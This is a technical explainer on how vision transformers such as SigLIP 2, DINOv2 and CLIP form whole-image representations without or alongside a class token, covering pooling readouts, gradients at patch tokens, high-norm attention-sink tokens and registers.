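# Global image representation in vision transformers without a classification token

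## How a vision transformer arrives at one description of an image

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches and represents each patch with a vector called a patch token. Many uses require a more compact description. A classifier assigns one label to the whole image, and an image search compares one vector per image with one vector per query. Many vision transformers therefore include an additional learned token, called the class token or CLS token, which corresponds to no patch and whose final value describes the whole image. SigLIP 2, an image encoder from Google DeepMind, has no class token, and neither does the encoder in Qwen2.5-VL, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team that answers questions about images. In such a network, any information the layers compute about the whole image remains in the patch tokens unless a final step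 combines them.

In both kinds of network, researchers have found a few patch tokens that differ sharply from their neighbours, often in plain background. Following an image through the network helps show what could make them different.

### From pixels to tokens

The basic design comes from *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The network cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches with sides of $P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches yields a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch starts as a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned matrix turns into a vector of fixed length. In the "Base" model this vector also happens to have 768 entries, and 12 layers process it.

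The layers that follow don't account for the order of the patches, so shuffling the patches would only shuffle the output vectors in the same way. To mark where each patch came from, the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector that depends on the patch's place in the grid but not on the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested the effect by fitting a classifier on five examples per class. Accuracy was 61.4% without position embeddings and 64.2% with them, and more elaborate two-dimensional schemes did no better than numbering the patches. After training, the embeddings of nearby patches resembled each other, as did those within a row or column, so the network had learned the layout of the grid by itself.

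In a model without a class token, the position embedding is the only part of the input at a given grid position that stays the same from image to image. It therefore allows the network to give a particular patch, such as the top-left one, a special role regardless of what the image shows there.

Tokens exchange information through self-attention. Each layer multiplies every token by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Token $i$ then receives a weighted sum of all the values:

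$$\text{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The better token $i$'s query matches token $j$'s key, the more $j$'s value contributes to $i$'s output. The weights for each $i$ sum to one, so they cannot all be zero, even when no other token contains useful information. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. In the original model, some heads attended to most of the image even in the lowest layers, and the average attention distance grew with depth. A patch token therefore contains information from other patches quite early in the network.

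Many newer encoders also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the patch's coordinates. The rotation makes the comparison between two tokens depend on their positions without adding a vector to either token.

The result of attention does not replace the token. The layer adds it on top, and then does the same with the output of a small two-layer network (an MLP) that works on each token separately:

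$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

In the residual update, each layer adds its output to the token. A token is therefore the sum of its patch embedding, its position embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Its norm, $\lVert z \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_d z_d^2}$, is the length of that sum, and it can become very large if a layer adds a large vector to the token.

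LN stands for layer normalisation, which brings each token to a standard scale before attention or the MLP operates on it. The layers therefore respond to a token's direction and hardly at all to its length. However, a token's length affects how far a layer's output can turn it. Adding a vector of length 5 at a right angle turns a token of length 10 by about 27 degrees, but a token of length 100 by only about 3 degrees. A very long token therefore barely changes direction in later layers unless they add an equally long vector.

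### From many tokens to one vector

After the last layer the network holds $N$ patch tokens $z_1, \dots, z_N$ and, in some models, a class token $z_0$. The step that turns them into a single image vector $y$ is the readout. With a class token there is little to do:

$$y = \text{LN}(z_0)$$

Average pooling takes the mean of the patch tokens instead:

$$y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i$$

Attention pooling also adds up the patch tokens, but with weights that depend on their content. A learned query $q$, the probe, is the same for every image, and the readout compares it with a key from each patch token:

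$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, W_v z_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot W_k z_i)}{\sum_{j} \exp(q \cdot W_k z_j)}$$

The learned matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ produce the keys and values. *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues, 2024) gives this form, written here for a single head.

The probe resembles a class token but enters only after the last layer. A class token takes part in every layer, gathering information from the patch tokens, which can in turn gather information from it. This gives the network a shared place to store whole-image information while it is still computing. The probe cannot serve this purpose because the patch tokens never receive anything from it. Average pooling does not provide such a place either. It gives every patch token the same weight, so training pushes all of them to contribute to the image vector. Their influence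 can still differ, because unless the tokens are normalised first, one whose vector is ten times as long as the others counts as much as ten of them in the mean.

No readout is best in every case. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first got very poor results from average pooling, but traced the whole gap with the class token to the learning rate. With a suitable learning rate, the two performed equally well. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) found that the ranking depends on the task. In its vision experiments, average pooling led the fixed methods on segmentation, on filling in missing image regions and on a dataset of scenes, while the class token usually led on large or fine-grained classification sets. Attention pooling often trailed unless there was plenty of training data.

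Current encoders are just as divided over the class token. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model trained on images without captions or labels. It has a class token and four registers, which are extra tokens without an image patch that give the network somewhere else to put global information. CLIP, which made training on image-caption pairs popular, also has a class token. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the same family as CLIP that ends in attention pooling instead. When Nepal and B.K. (2026) replaced CLIP with SigLIP 2 in *Modernising the Compressed-Domain Video Captioner*, they had to feed the captioner the attention-pooled output in place of the class token.

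SigLIP 2's patch tokens are also trained in two ways. They are pooled into a vector that has to match the right caption, and a text decoder used only during training works directly from the unpooled tokens to write captions and locate objects. Replacing a token's local content with a summary of the image would help with caption matching but probably hurt the decoder's tasks.

Average pooling is still used mainly in models that shrink their token grid as they go deeper. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) averages the final patch tokens for two of these, Swin v2 and PVT v2, following their official code. The model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) uses attention pooling but keeps a class token among the tokens the probe attends to. Bolya, Huang and colleagues found that keeping the class token was important for small models.

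AIM, the model of El-Nouby and colleagues, does not produce a vector for the whole image during pre-training. The network learns to predict each patch from the ones before it, and the loss applies to each patch separately. After pre-training, the researchers freeze the network and train an attention-pooling readout together with a classifier. That classifier reaches 84.0% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, so the patch tokens must contain a good deal of information about what the picture shows.

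### Encoders that hand over all their tokens

A vision-language model takes an image and a text and produces text. It usually has three parts: an image encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size the language model uses, and the language model itself. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, calls the encoder's output vectors "visual tokens". Using that name only for the language model's input is safer, because the projector often merges several patch tokens into one.

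Most of these systems skip the readout. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors pass through the projector and then enter the language model's context like any other token embeddings. Its successor does the same, using a two-layer MLP to compress each 2 × 2 group of patch features into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The successor's encoder has the SigLIP 2 architecture and starts from the published SigLIP 2 weights, but the system does not use the pooled vector. The language model also receives features from three depths of the encoder, added at its first three layers, so it does not depend only on the encoder's final features.

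Gemma 3, a Google model, averages patch tokens before projecting them. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an older SigLIP encoder produces a 64 × 64 grid of patch tokens, which local averaging reduces to 16 × 16, or 256 visual tokens. Each visual token averages only 16 neighbouring patch tokens, so it doesn't describe the whole image. But if one of the 16 vectors is far longer than the rest, it makes up most of the resulting visual token. IBM's document-search model moves further away from a single description of the image. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) removes SigLIP 2's pooling head entirely and passes between 144 and 720 visual tokens per page to a text encoder.

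Encoders can also differ in how their patch tokens collect information from the whole image. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder in which only four layers use attention across the full image. The other layers limit attention to windows of at most 8 × 8 patches, which saves computation on large images. A patch token can therefore collect information from the far side of the image only in those four layers.

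| Encoder | Extra tokens | Position signal | What leaves the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vision transformer | class token | learned embeddings | class token |
| DINOv3 | class token, four registers | rotary | class token; patch tokens for local tasks |
| Perception Encoder | class token | learned embeddings and rotary | attention pooling over patch tokens and class token |
| SigLIP 2 | none | learned embeddings | attention pooling over patch tokens |
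| AIM | none | fixed sinusoidal embeddings | attention pooling, trained afterwards |
| Encoder of Qwen3-VL | none | learned embeddings and rotary | all patch tokens, merged 2 × 2 |

To find which parts of an image led to an output, people often compute an attribution map, a heatmap that assigns each patch or token a share of the responsibility for that output. The map shows each share at the token's original position. By the last layer, however, a token may hold information from anywhere in the image, so a bright square on an empty patch of sky does not necessarily mean that the sky mattered.

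### Four questions about an unusual token

Whether such a square is worth examining depends on what its token does. People often confuse four properties here, each of which has its own test.

A high norm is the easiest property to check. In a histogram of every token's norm over many images, high-norm tokens form a small group far to the right of the rest. The result depends on the layer. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues, 2026) divides each norm by the median for that image and layer so that norms can be compared across layers. In SigLIP 2, it finds a few patch tokens with very high norms from block 6 of 12 onwards. In DINOv3, the high-norm tokens are mainly the registers.

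Does it attract attention? The measure is the token's share of the attention weights, averaged over the tokens that do the attending:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{ij}$$

If attention were spread evenly over 196 tokens, each would receive about 0.5%. A token that receives a large share regardless of the image or the query is an attention sink. A token's average share depends on whose attention is averaged, because it can receive a lot of attention from the other patches in a middle layer and almost none from the probe at the end.

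Researchers use a linear probe (unrelated to the probe in attention pooling) to test whether a token holds information about the whole image. They freeze the model, take a single token from each of many images, and train a linear classifier to predict the image's label from that token alone. The token counts as global if this classifier is more accurate than one trained on ordinary patch tokens. Beating chance is not enough, because ordinary tokens will also do that: attention has mixed each of them with the others, and some lie on the object itself.

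The fourth question is whether altering the token changes the output. The simplest test is ablation, which deletes the token or overwrites it with zeros or an average. Swapping in the token from the same position in another image is more informative. If the output moves towards the output for the other image, the token carried content that the rest of the network uses. If deleting the token harms the output but swapping it does not, the network needs a token in that position, but it matters little which image the token came from.

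The equations above give no reason to assume that a token with one of these four properties has the others. Wyatt and colleagues combine three of them when they define sinks as high-norm tokens that hold global image context. Layer normalisation removes a token's length before the keys are computed, so making a token ten times longer would leave the attention it draws in the next layer practically unchanged. Long tokens may well attract attention, but only because of their direction. A token that draws attention does not necessarily pass on much content, because its contribution is its attention weight times its value vector. If that vector is tiny, the token can receive most of the attention and contribute almost nothing.

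Tokens do not need a high norm to carry global content either. When Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3 for longer, the registers kept the norms of its patch tokens stable. But the patch tokens grew increasingly similar to the class token, and accuracy on segmentation, which depends on local detail, fell. Similarity to the class token is weaker evidence than a linear probe, but together with the loss of local detail it suggests that whole-image content spread through tokens whose norms look normal in a histogram.

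A linear probe has the opposite weakness, since an outside classifier can extract information that the model doesn't use. For example, the information could be in a token to which the readout gives almost no weight.

In the intervention, Wyatt and colleagues kept a random 10% of SigLIP 2's 441 patch tokens from transformer block 6 onwards, in square blocks, and checked whether a classifier on the pooled output still gave its original answer. It did in only 8.7% of draws. The figure rose to 36.6% when they also kept the five tokens with the highest norm, but only to 11.7% when they kept five random tokens instead. The high-norm tokens therefore affect the output far more than their number would suggest. However, the test is not decisive. The main experiments do not measure how much attention these tokens receive, and the classifier never reads them individually. The experiments also do not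 swap the tokens between images, so it is unclear whether the network needed the information in them or just their presence. Removing a token shifts its share of attention to the others, which alone can disrupt every later layer.

Protecting the five longest tokens also helped when pruning earlier, at block 3, raising the figure from 0.6% to 10.6%. Most of these were not the tokens that end up long in the intact network, where only 3.1% of the final block's top five were already in the top five at block 3, compared with 80% at block 6. Wyatt and colleagues conclude that the protected tokens take on the role after the pruning, which would mean that the experiment partly created the tokens whose importance it measured.

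## Image classifiers that average their patch tokens

An image classifier with average pooling is the simplest vision transformer without a class token. A linear classifier turns the mean of the final patch tokens into one score, or logit, per class. The classifier gets all its information about the image from the patch tokens, so either many of them hold global information or a few supply most of it.

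Accuracy gives little reason to prefer average pooling over a class token, or the reverse. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the two performed similarly after adjusting the learning rate, and later comparisons agree. On DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021) reports 72.4% accuracy on ImageNet with average pooling and 72.2% with a class token. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (Lee, Ham and Kim, 2025) reports 72.40% and 72.14%. When Mao and colleagues added small pixel changes computed to mislead the model, the gap widened to 28.4% with average pooling against 22.3% with a class token, so two networks can have similar accuracy on ordinary images and still work differently inside.

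### The gradient at each patch token

The readout affects the tokens because it determines how the training signal reaches them. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token is the direction in which a small change to the token would raise the loss fastest, and training tries to move the token the opposite way. Let $y$ be the image vector, $w_c$ the classifier's weight vector for class $c$, $p_c$ the probability it gives that class, and $t$ the correct class. With the usual loss, $L = -\log p_t$, the gradient at the image vector is

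$$g = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} = \sum_c p_c\, w_c - w_t$$

A step against $g$ takes $y$ towards the weight vector of the correct class and away from those of the classes that currently have a high probability. Under average pooling, $y$ is the mean of the final patch tokens, so each of them gets the same gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{N}\, g$$

It doesn't matter what the patch shows or where it lies. With a class token, $y$ depends only on $z_0$:

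$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0} = g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \geq 1$$

In a class-token network, the final patch tokens get no gradient, and those from earlier layers get it only through attention. In the last attention layer the class token collects $\sum_j A_{0j} v_j$. Leaving out the matrices and the MLP in between, the gradient at the value $v_j$ is therefore $A_{0j}\, g$, where $g$ is the gradient at the class token. The path through the keys also contains the factor $A_{0j}$, so a patch that gets almost no attention from the class token in that layer gets almost no gradient from it.

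Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs receives an image with four patches. The first patch shows a cat and the other three show lawn. The weight vectors are (1, 0) for cat and (0, 1) for dog, so a token's two entries are its scores for the two classes. If the final tokens are (4, 0), (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, 1), their mean is (1, 1) and each class has a probability of 50%. The correct answer is cat, so $g$ = (−0.5, 0.5). In the class-token network of this example, the class token also ends at (1, 1), and in the last layer it gives 70% of its attention to the cat patch and 10% to each lawn patch.

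| Patch | Average pooling: gradient at the final token | Class token: gradient at the final token | Class token: gradient at the value in the last attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (−0.125, 0.125) | (0, 0) | (−0.35, 0.35) |
| Each lawn patch | (−0.125, 0.125) | (0, 0) | (−0.05, 0.05) |

If training could move the tokens directly, a step of size 1 under average pooling would raise the probability of cat to 56%. The step would add (0.125, −0.125) to each of the four tokens, so the lawn tokens would move as far towards "cat" as the cat token.

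Training changes weights that all positions and all images share. A change that turned every lawn token towards "cat" would make the classifier worse on images of dogs on lawns. The lawn tokens can move towards the correct class for both animals only if attention brings them information about the animal in the picture. An equal gradient can therefore lead every patch token to carry global information.

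However, the loss depends only on the mean, so it doesn't require an even spread. Lengthening the cat token to (8, 0) would give a mean of (2, 1) and the right answer, even though all three lawn tokens still favoured "dog". Average pooling pushes every patch token towards the correct class without singling one out, but one token can still supply most of the score.

The equal treatment also ends one step before the readout. As *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) points out, a class-token readout uses only one row of the last layer's attention matrix, while average pooling uses all of them. Averaging what the patch tokens receive in that layer gives

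$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_j s_j\, v_j$$

where $s_j$ is the average share of attention that token $j$ gets. If one token in a grid of 196 drew half of the attention from every patch, its value would have a weight of 0.5 in this sum, compared with about 0.005 if attention were even. Its gradient through this path would be a hundred times larger too. An attention sink can therefore have a special role in an average-pooled network even though the readout itself treats all tokens alike.

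The effect of a final normalisation layer on this derivation depends on whether the layer comes before or after the average. If it comes after, every patch token still gets the same gradient, and long tokens still count for more in the mean. If it comes before, as in the equations of Lee and colleagues, the tokens have about the same length when they are averaged, but their gradients are no longer equal. Normalisation divides each token by its own scale, so a token ten times as long as another in the same direction gets a tenth of the gradient. It also removes the part of the gradient that would only lengthen or shorten the token. In a class-token network, the gradient at the final patch tokens is zero with or without normalisation.

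### Single tokens from average-pooled networks

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared a class-token model with a vision transformer trained with average pooling, using the same settings apart from a lower learning rate. They measured how closely each final token matched each patch of the input image using centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when two sets of vectors represent the same images as similar. In the class-token model, tokens from the interior of the image matched their own patches best, but this link was much weaker with average pooling.

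A token could lose the link to its own patch by becoming global or by losing information. To tell these apart, Raghu and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens, using ten ImageNet images per class. In the higher layers, the probes did well on average for the average-pooled network but poorly for the patch tokens of the class-token network. They also trained a probe on only the first token of the average-pooled network, which belongs to the top-left corner of the image. This probe performed very badly in the early layers, but in the last layer it almost matched a probe on the average of all tokens. A corner patch seldom shows enough of the object to identify it, so most of the information this probe used in the last layer must have come from other patches. Raghu and colleagues concluded that the tokens in the later layers were largely interchangeable.

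Another way to inspect an average-pooled network is to apply its own classifier to each token before the average. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, uses the fact that a linear classifier gives the same result in either order:

$$w_c \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i\Big) + b_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(w_c \cdot z_i + b_c\right)$$

The logit for the image is the mean of the logits at each position. Karjauv computed the position logits for five ImageNet classifiers and counted the images in which at least one position outside the object's bounding box gave the correct class. In the two networks with attention, Swin and MaxViT, this happened in 89.2% and 90.3% of images. When Karjauv hid the object, the figures fell to 35.8% and 37.9%, so much of the class evidence in the background had come from the object.

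Three convolutional networks that also end in average pooling had at least one correct background position in only 34.5% to 55.3% of images. Their final positions also receive equal gradients, but the networks have no attention to carry information across the image in a single layer. The difference fits the argument that equal gradients make patch tokens global only if information has a route between patches. However, the convolutional networks differ from the transformers in other ways too, and the criterion is lenient, since a single global token in the background could meet it.

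Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied each model's own classifier to every final patch token and recorded how often the correct class ranked first. In an average-pooled ViT-B/16 (the Base model with 16-pixel patches), it ranked first for 52.09% of patch tokens, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The class information is therefore not confined to a few tokens, but almost half of them fail this test, which suggests that the tokens are not fully interchangeable. The figure was higher, at 67.04%, in a ViT-B/16 with a class token, even though its classifier had received only the class token during training.

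The choice of method may explain much of the difference between these results and those of Raghu and colleagues. They trained a separate probe for each position, so each probe could adapt to the tokens there. The model's own classifier uses the same weights at every position, and average pooling trains it only on the mean of the tokens. If tokens carry large components that depend on their positions and cancel in the mean, the classifier can label the image correctly but mislabel many individual tokens. On this reading, average pooling spreads class information widely, but in a form that varies by position. Vilas and colleagues also found at least one correctly classified token in 98.53% of images, although the model classified only 84.13% of images correctly.

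Not all the class information in a background token comes from the object. After Karjauv hid the object, more than a third of images still had at least one background position that was classified correctly. Vilas and colleagues found something similar in ViT-B/32, a class-token network with 32-pixel patches. The network's own classifier correctly labeled 56.24% of the tokens on the surroundings, and 38.68% after they removed the tokens on the object. Some backgrounds are good clues to the class, so a correct label for a patch of water does not necessarily mean that its token is global.

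### Patch tokens in networks that have a class token

The good result for the class-token ViT-B/16 is surprising because its final patch tokens get no gradient. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) had found a similar result in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*. They took a ViT-B/16 with 84.20% ImageNet accuracy and, without retraining, applied its classifier to one final patch token at a time instead of the class token. Accuracy averaged 75.75% across patch positions and was 80.16% at the best one.

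Ghiasi and colleagues found that the features they visualised stayed local until the last layer. For instance, a layer 5 feature that responded to gravel was active on the gravel in a photograph but not on the lizard standing there. A last-layer feature that responded to shopping carts was active almost uniformly across the image. They described the last layer as a learned form of pooling that affects all the tokens. They said this contradicted Raghu and colleagues, who had found good localisation throughout the network and had linked its loss to average pooling.

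Both groups found that patch tokens stayed local in the layers before the last, but they disagree about the final patch tokens of class-token networks. Raghu and colleagues trained new probes on a few images per class, using a ViT-B/32 trained on JFT-300M, a large Google dataset. Ghiasi and colleagues used the existing classifier of a network already trained to classify ImageNet. Patch size is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since Vilas and colleagues found the correct class in 60.73% of the final patch tokens of their own ViT-B/32, which was also trained to classify ImageNet. The training data or the type of classifier could explain it, and running both tests on the same network would help to separate these causes.

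The gradients suggest why both results could be right. The loss does not determine what the final patch tokens of a class-token network contain. These tokens pass through the same last layer as the class token, with the same weights. If their queries in that layer resemble the class token's query, they collect a similar mixture of values, and the classifier can work almost as well on them. Otherwise, they can stay local without increasing the loss. Two networks with equal accuracy could therefore have quite different final patch tokens. When global information does spread to the patches, it may spread unevenly. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found that the patches most similar to the class token lay mainly in the background, and in some models global information gathers in a few high-norm patches.

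Patch tokens can therefore carry global information without average pooling, although average pooling gives each of them a direct gradient. Ghiasi and colleagues' results do not contradict Raghu and colleagues' finding about the average-pooled network, because Ghiasi and colleagues tested single patch tokens only in a class-token network.

Several experiments suggest that the patch tokens in a class-token network do not get the information they hold from the class token. Ghiasi and colleagues kept the class token out of the first 11 layers, so that the patch tokens could exchange information only with each other, and inserted one in layer 12 that was the same for every image. The network still classified 78.61% of images correctly, so a single layer was enough for the class token to collect most of the information needed for classification.

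*Lab Note*, a blog post from January 2026, describes a swap test on five pretrained models: ViT, DeiT, BEiT, DINOv2 and CLIP. The test shuffles the class tokens among 128 images at a chosen layer, then runs the remaining layers. Linear probes show that label information builds up gradually in the class token. However, swapping the tokens does not reduce accuracy until the last few layers, so the models don't use the label information in the earlier class tokens.

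Some of these models also use the patch tokens or another extra token in their final readout, which could hide an effect of the shuffling. When the experiment switched off these additional readouts in DeiT and DINOv2, shuffling in the last layer reduced accuracy to chance, as expected. The CLIP version used only the average of the patch tokens, and shuffling had little effect at any layer, so CLIP's patch tokens evidently didn't depend on what the class token contained. However, classification from that average was poor, and a probe on the final class token did better, which suggests that averaging the patch tokens didn't recover everything the class token contained.

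When Vilas and colleagues removed the patch tokens' attention to the class token in their ViT-B/32, the share of patch tokens that encoded the correct class did not change. When they removed the patch tokens' attention to each other, it fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. Patch tokens became informative by exchanging information with each other, which they can also do in a network without a class token.

*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) gives a theoretical result for a simplified network with only attention and residual connections. If every patch token gives the class token at least a fixed share of its attention in every layer from some point on, the directions of all the patch tokens converge to that of the class token as the number of layers grows. This could be another way for patch tokens to come to identify the class in networks where they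 attend strongly to the class token. ViT-B/32 did not need it, because its patch tokens still identified the class when Vilas and colleagues cut their attention to the class token.

### When only the average is informative

An average-pooled classifier averages its patch tokens as part of training. Other encoders are trained differently and their patch tokens are averaged only afterwards, so the average sends no gradient back to them. In *SiamJEPA*, Yamada (2026) tested how much information single tokens hold in encoders of this second kind. The tested encoders have a class token during training, but the evaluation uses only their patch tokens.

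The encoders learn without labels. Two copies of the encoder each receive a different part of an image, and a predictor estimates the vectors that a third, slowly updated copy, the teacher, produces for the hidden patches. A second term in the loss encourages agreement between the global descriptions from the two parts. Yamada varied the strength of this term and, in some versions, shuffled the teacher's patch tokens so that the encoder could not rely on the position of each target.

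Yamada froze each trained encoder and trained a linear classifier on the average of all 196 patch tokens. Yamada then tested the classifier on a single random patch token. The encoder had still processed the whole image, so that token could include information from the other patches.

| Training | Accuracy from one patch token | Accuracy from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled targets | 54.2% | 71.1% |
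| Targets in order, strong agreement term | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Targets in order, weak agreement term | 1.8% | 68.2% |
| Shuffled for 200 epochs, then in order | 22.9% | 73.3% |

Patch tokens can work well for classification when averaged even if they work poorly alone. When Yamada averaged the tokens, the encoder with the weak agreement term beat the one with the strong term, yet one of its tokens alone was almost useless to the classifier. Yamada suggests that each token in that encoder has a large component specific to its position, and that these components cancel only in the average. The same kind of cancellation could explain why so many tokens failed in the average-pooled network of Vilas and colleagues.

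Shuffling the targets had the opposite effect. A separate probe recovered a token's place in the grid 94.3% of the time when the targets stayed in order and the agreement term was strong, but only 18.7% of the time when Yamada shuffled the targets. Making position less useful for the prediction task thus left each token with more information about the class and less about its place.

The percentages for single tokens are more useful as a ranking than as absolute values, because the classifier learned from averages of 196 tokens, which look quite different from a single token. A probe trained on single tokens, like those of Raghu and colleagues, might recover much more from the encoder that scored 1.8%. Yamada also trained each version only once. Still, the gap between 1.8% and 54.2% is far too large to come from the averaging step, which was the same for all four encoders. The difference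 arose during training, so adding average pooling to a finished encoder does not guarantee that its individual patch tokens describe the whole image.

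## Patches that hold whole-image information in DINOv2 and CLIP

DINOv2 and CLIP both have a class token, yet a few of their patch tokens still hold information about the whole image. The lack of a class token therefore cannot fully explain why this happens.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the effect. Darcet and colleagues wanted to explain why the patch tokens of DINOv2, a Meta model trained on images without labels, worked badly with LOST, an algorithm that finds objects by comparing patch features. The same tokens were very good for segmentation and depth estimation, and DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, had worked well with LOST. When they plotted the class token's attention over the image, DINO's map followed the objects, while DINOv2's map had isolated bright spots in the background.

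### High-norm tokens in DINOv2

The patches under the bright spots had unusually long output vectors. In the largest DINOv2 model, ViT-g, most patch tokens had a norm between 0 and 100, but a small, separate group had much higher norms. Darcet and colleagues set a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37% of the tokens exceeded it. The right cutoff varies from model to model.

These tokens became distinct from the rest around layer 15 of 40, and they appeared only after the first third of training. Of the six model sizes that Darcet and colleagues compared, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had them.

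Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the patch embedding, before any attention layer, and found that the patches that later became high-norm tokens were very similar to their neighbours. A patch of clear sky surrounded by more sky, for example, adds little to the description of the image, so the network can overwrite its token while losing little information.

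Where high-norm tokens appeared depended mostly on image content, but also on position in the grid. In the official DINOv2 model, they formed vertical stripes, and at some positions more than 20% of tokens had a high norm. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to the training code, which shrank the 16 × 16 grid of position embeddings to 7 × 7 for small image crops without smoothing it first, so some columns of embeddings received stronger gradients than others. With smoothing, the stripes disappeared. The tokens still appeared more often near the border, which Darcet and colleagues attribute to photographers' habit of putting the subject in the middle.

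### What a single token reveals

Darcet and colleagues then trained linear probes on single patch tokens, chosen at random from either the high-norm or the ordinary tokens. The table shows the probes' accuracy, in percent, on some of the datasets they used.

| Dataset | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Places205 (scenes) | 53.1 | 55.1 | 66.4 |
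| Caltech-101 (objects) | 73.2 | 97.6 | 96.9 |
| Aircraft models | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Bird species | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Car models | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

The difference is very large on the fine-grained datasets, where a patch of empty sky could not identify the aircraft on its own, but on ImageNet the high-norm tokens were only 3.2 points ahead. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* repeated the test on the same model size and found a much wider gap, with 68.3% accuracy for high-norm tokens and 50.0% for ordinary ones. Most of the discrepancy between the two tests comes from the ordinary tokens, since the results for high-norm tokens are nearly the same. The repeat used only 200,000 images to train its probes, which may have lowered accuracy more for the ordinary tokens.

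Probes recovered less local information from high-norm tokens than from ordinary ones. A linear probe identified the correct grid position for 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm tokens, and its average distance from the true position was 0.79 for ordinary tokens and 5.09 for high-norm ones. When a probe reconstructed the patch's pixels, the error was 18.38 for ordinary tokens and 25.23 for high-norm ones. The network adds position information to every token at the input, so high-norm tokens must have lost some of it in later layers.

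From these results, Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. The probes support the storage claim, but they can't show that later layers process or retrieve the stored information.

### Giving the network registers

If the network uses background patches as working space, it should stop doing so when it has another place to store information. Darcet and colleagues tested this by adding registers to the input. Each register starts from a learned value that is the same for every image, and it takes part in every layer. The network discards the registers at the end, so the training objective does not require any particular output from them.

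Darcet and colleagues trained three models with and without registers: a DINOv2 ViT-L, a ViT-B version of the supervised classifier DeiT-III, and a ViT-B/16 version of OpenCLIP, an open implementation of CLIP. With registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three. In DINOv2, the registers had the high norms instead. One register was enough to remove the visible spots from the attention maps, but they chose to use four, which add less than 2% to the computation.

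Registers hold the global information that a few high-norm patch tokens held before, and adding them leaves the other tokens mostly unchanged. Without registers, a probe on the aircraft dataset reached 73.3% accuracy from a high-norm token and 15.5% from an ordinary patch token. With one register, no high-norm patch tokens remained, and the probe reached 71.1% from the register and 14.5% from an ordinary patch token. Accuracy from the class token changed little, from 84.6% to 85.2%. Ordinary tokens also kept about the same amount of local information, with a position probe scoring 66.3% without registers and 65.8% with four.

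This fits the modest gains on most tasks. DINOv2's segmentation score rose from 46.6 to 47.9 and its ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8%, while DeiT-III and OpenCLIP barely changed on either. Object discovery with LOST is more sensitive to a few odd patches. On the VOC 2007 images, DINOv2's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 and DeiT-III's from 11.7 to 27.1, but OpenCLIP's fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

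Registers move the attention sink from background patches to added tokens, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), so the underlying behaviour remains. The registers may also hold different content from the patches they replace. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) broke DINOv2's tokens down into separate features and found that register features corresponded more closely to recognisable concepts, while those of high-norm patches related more to structure and texture. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a register is simply a high-norm patch token in a better place.

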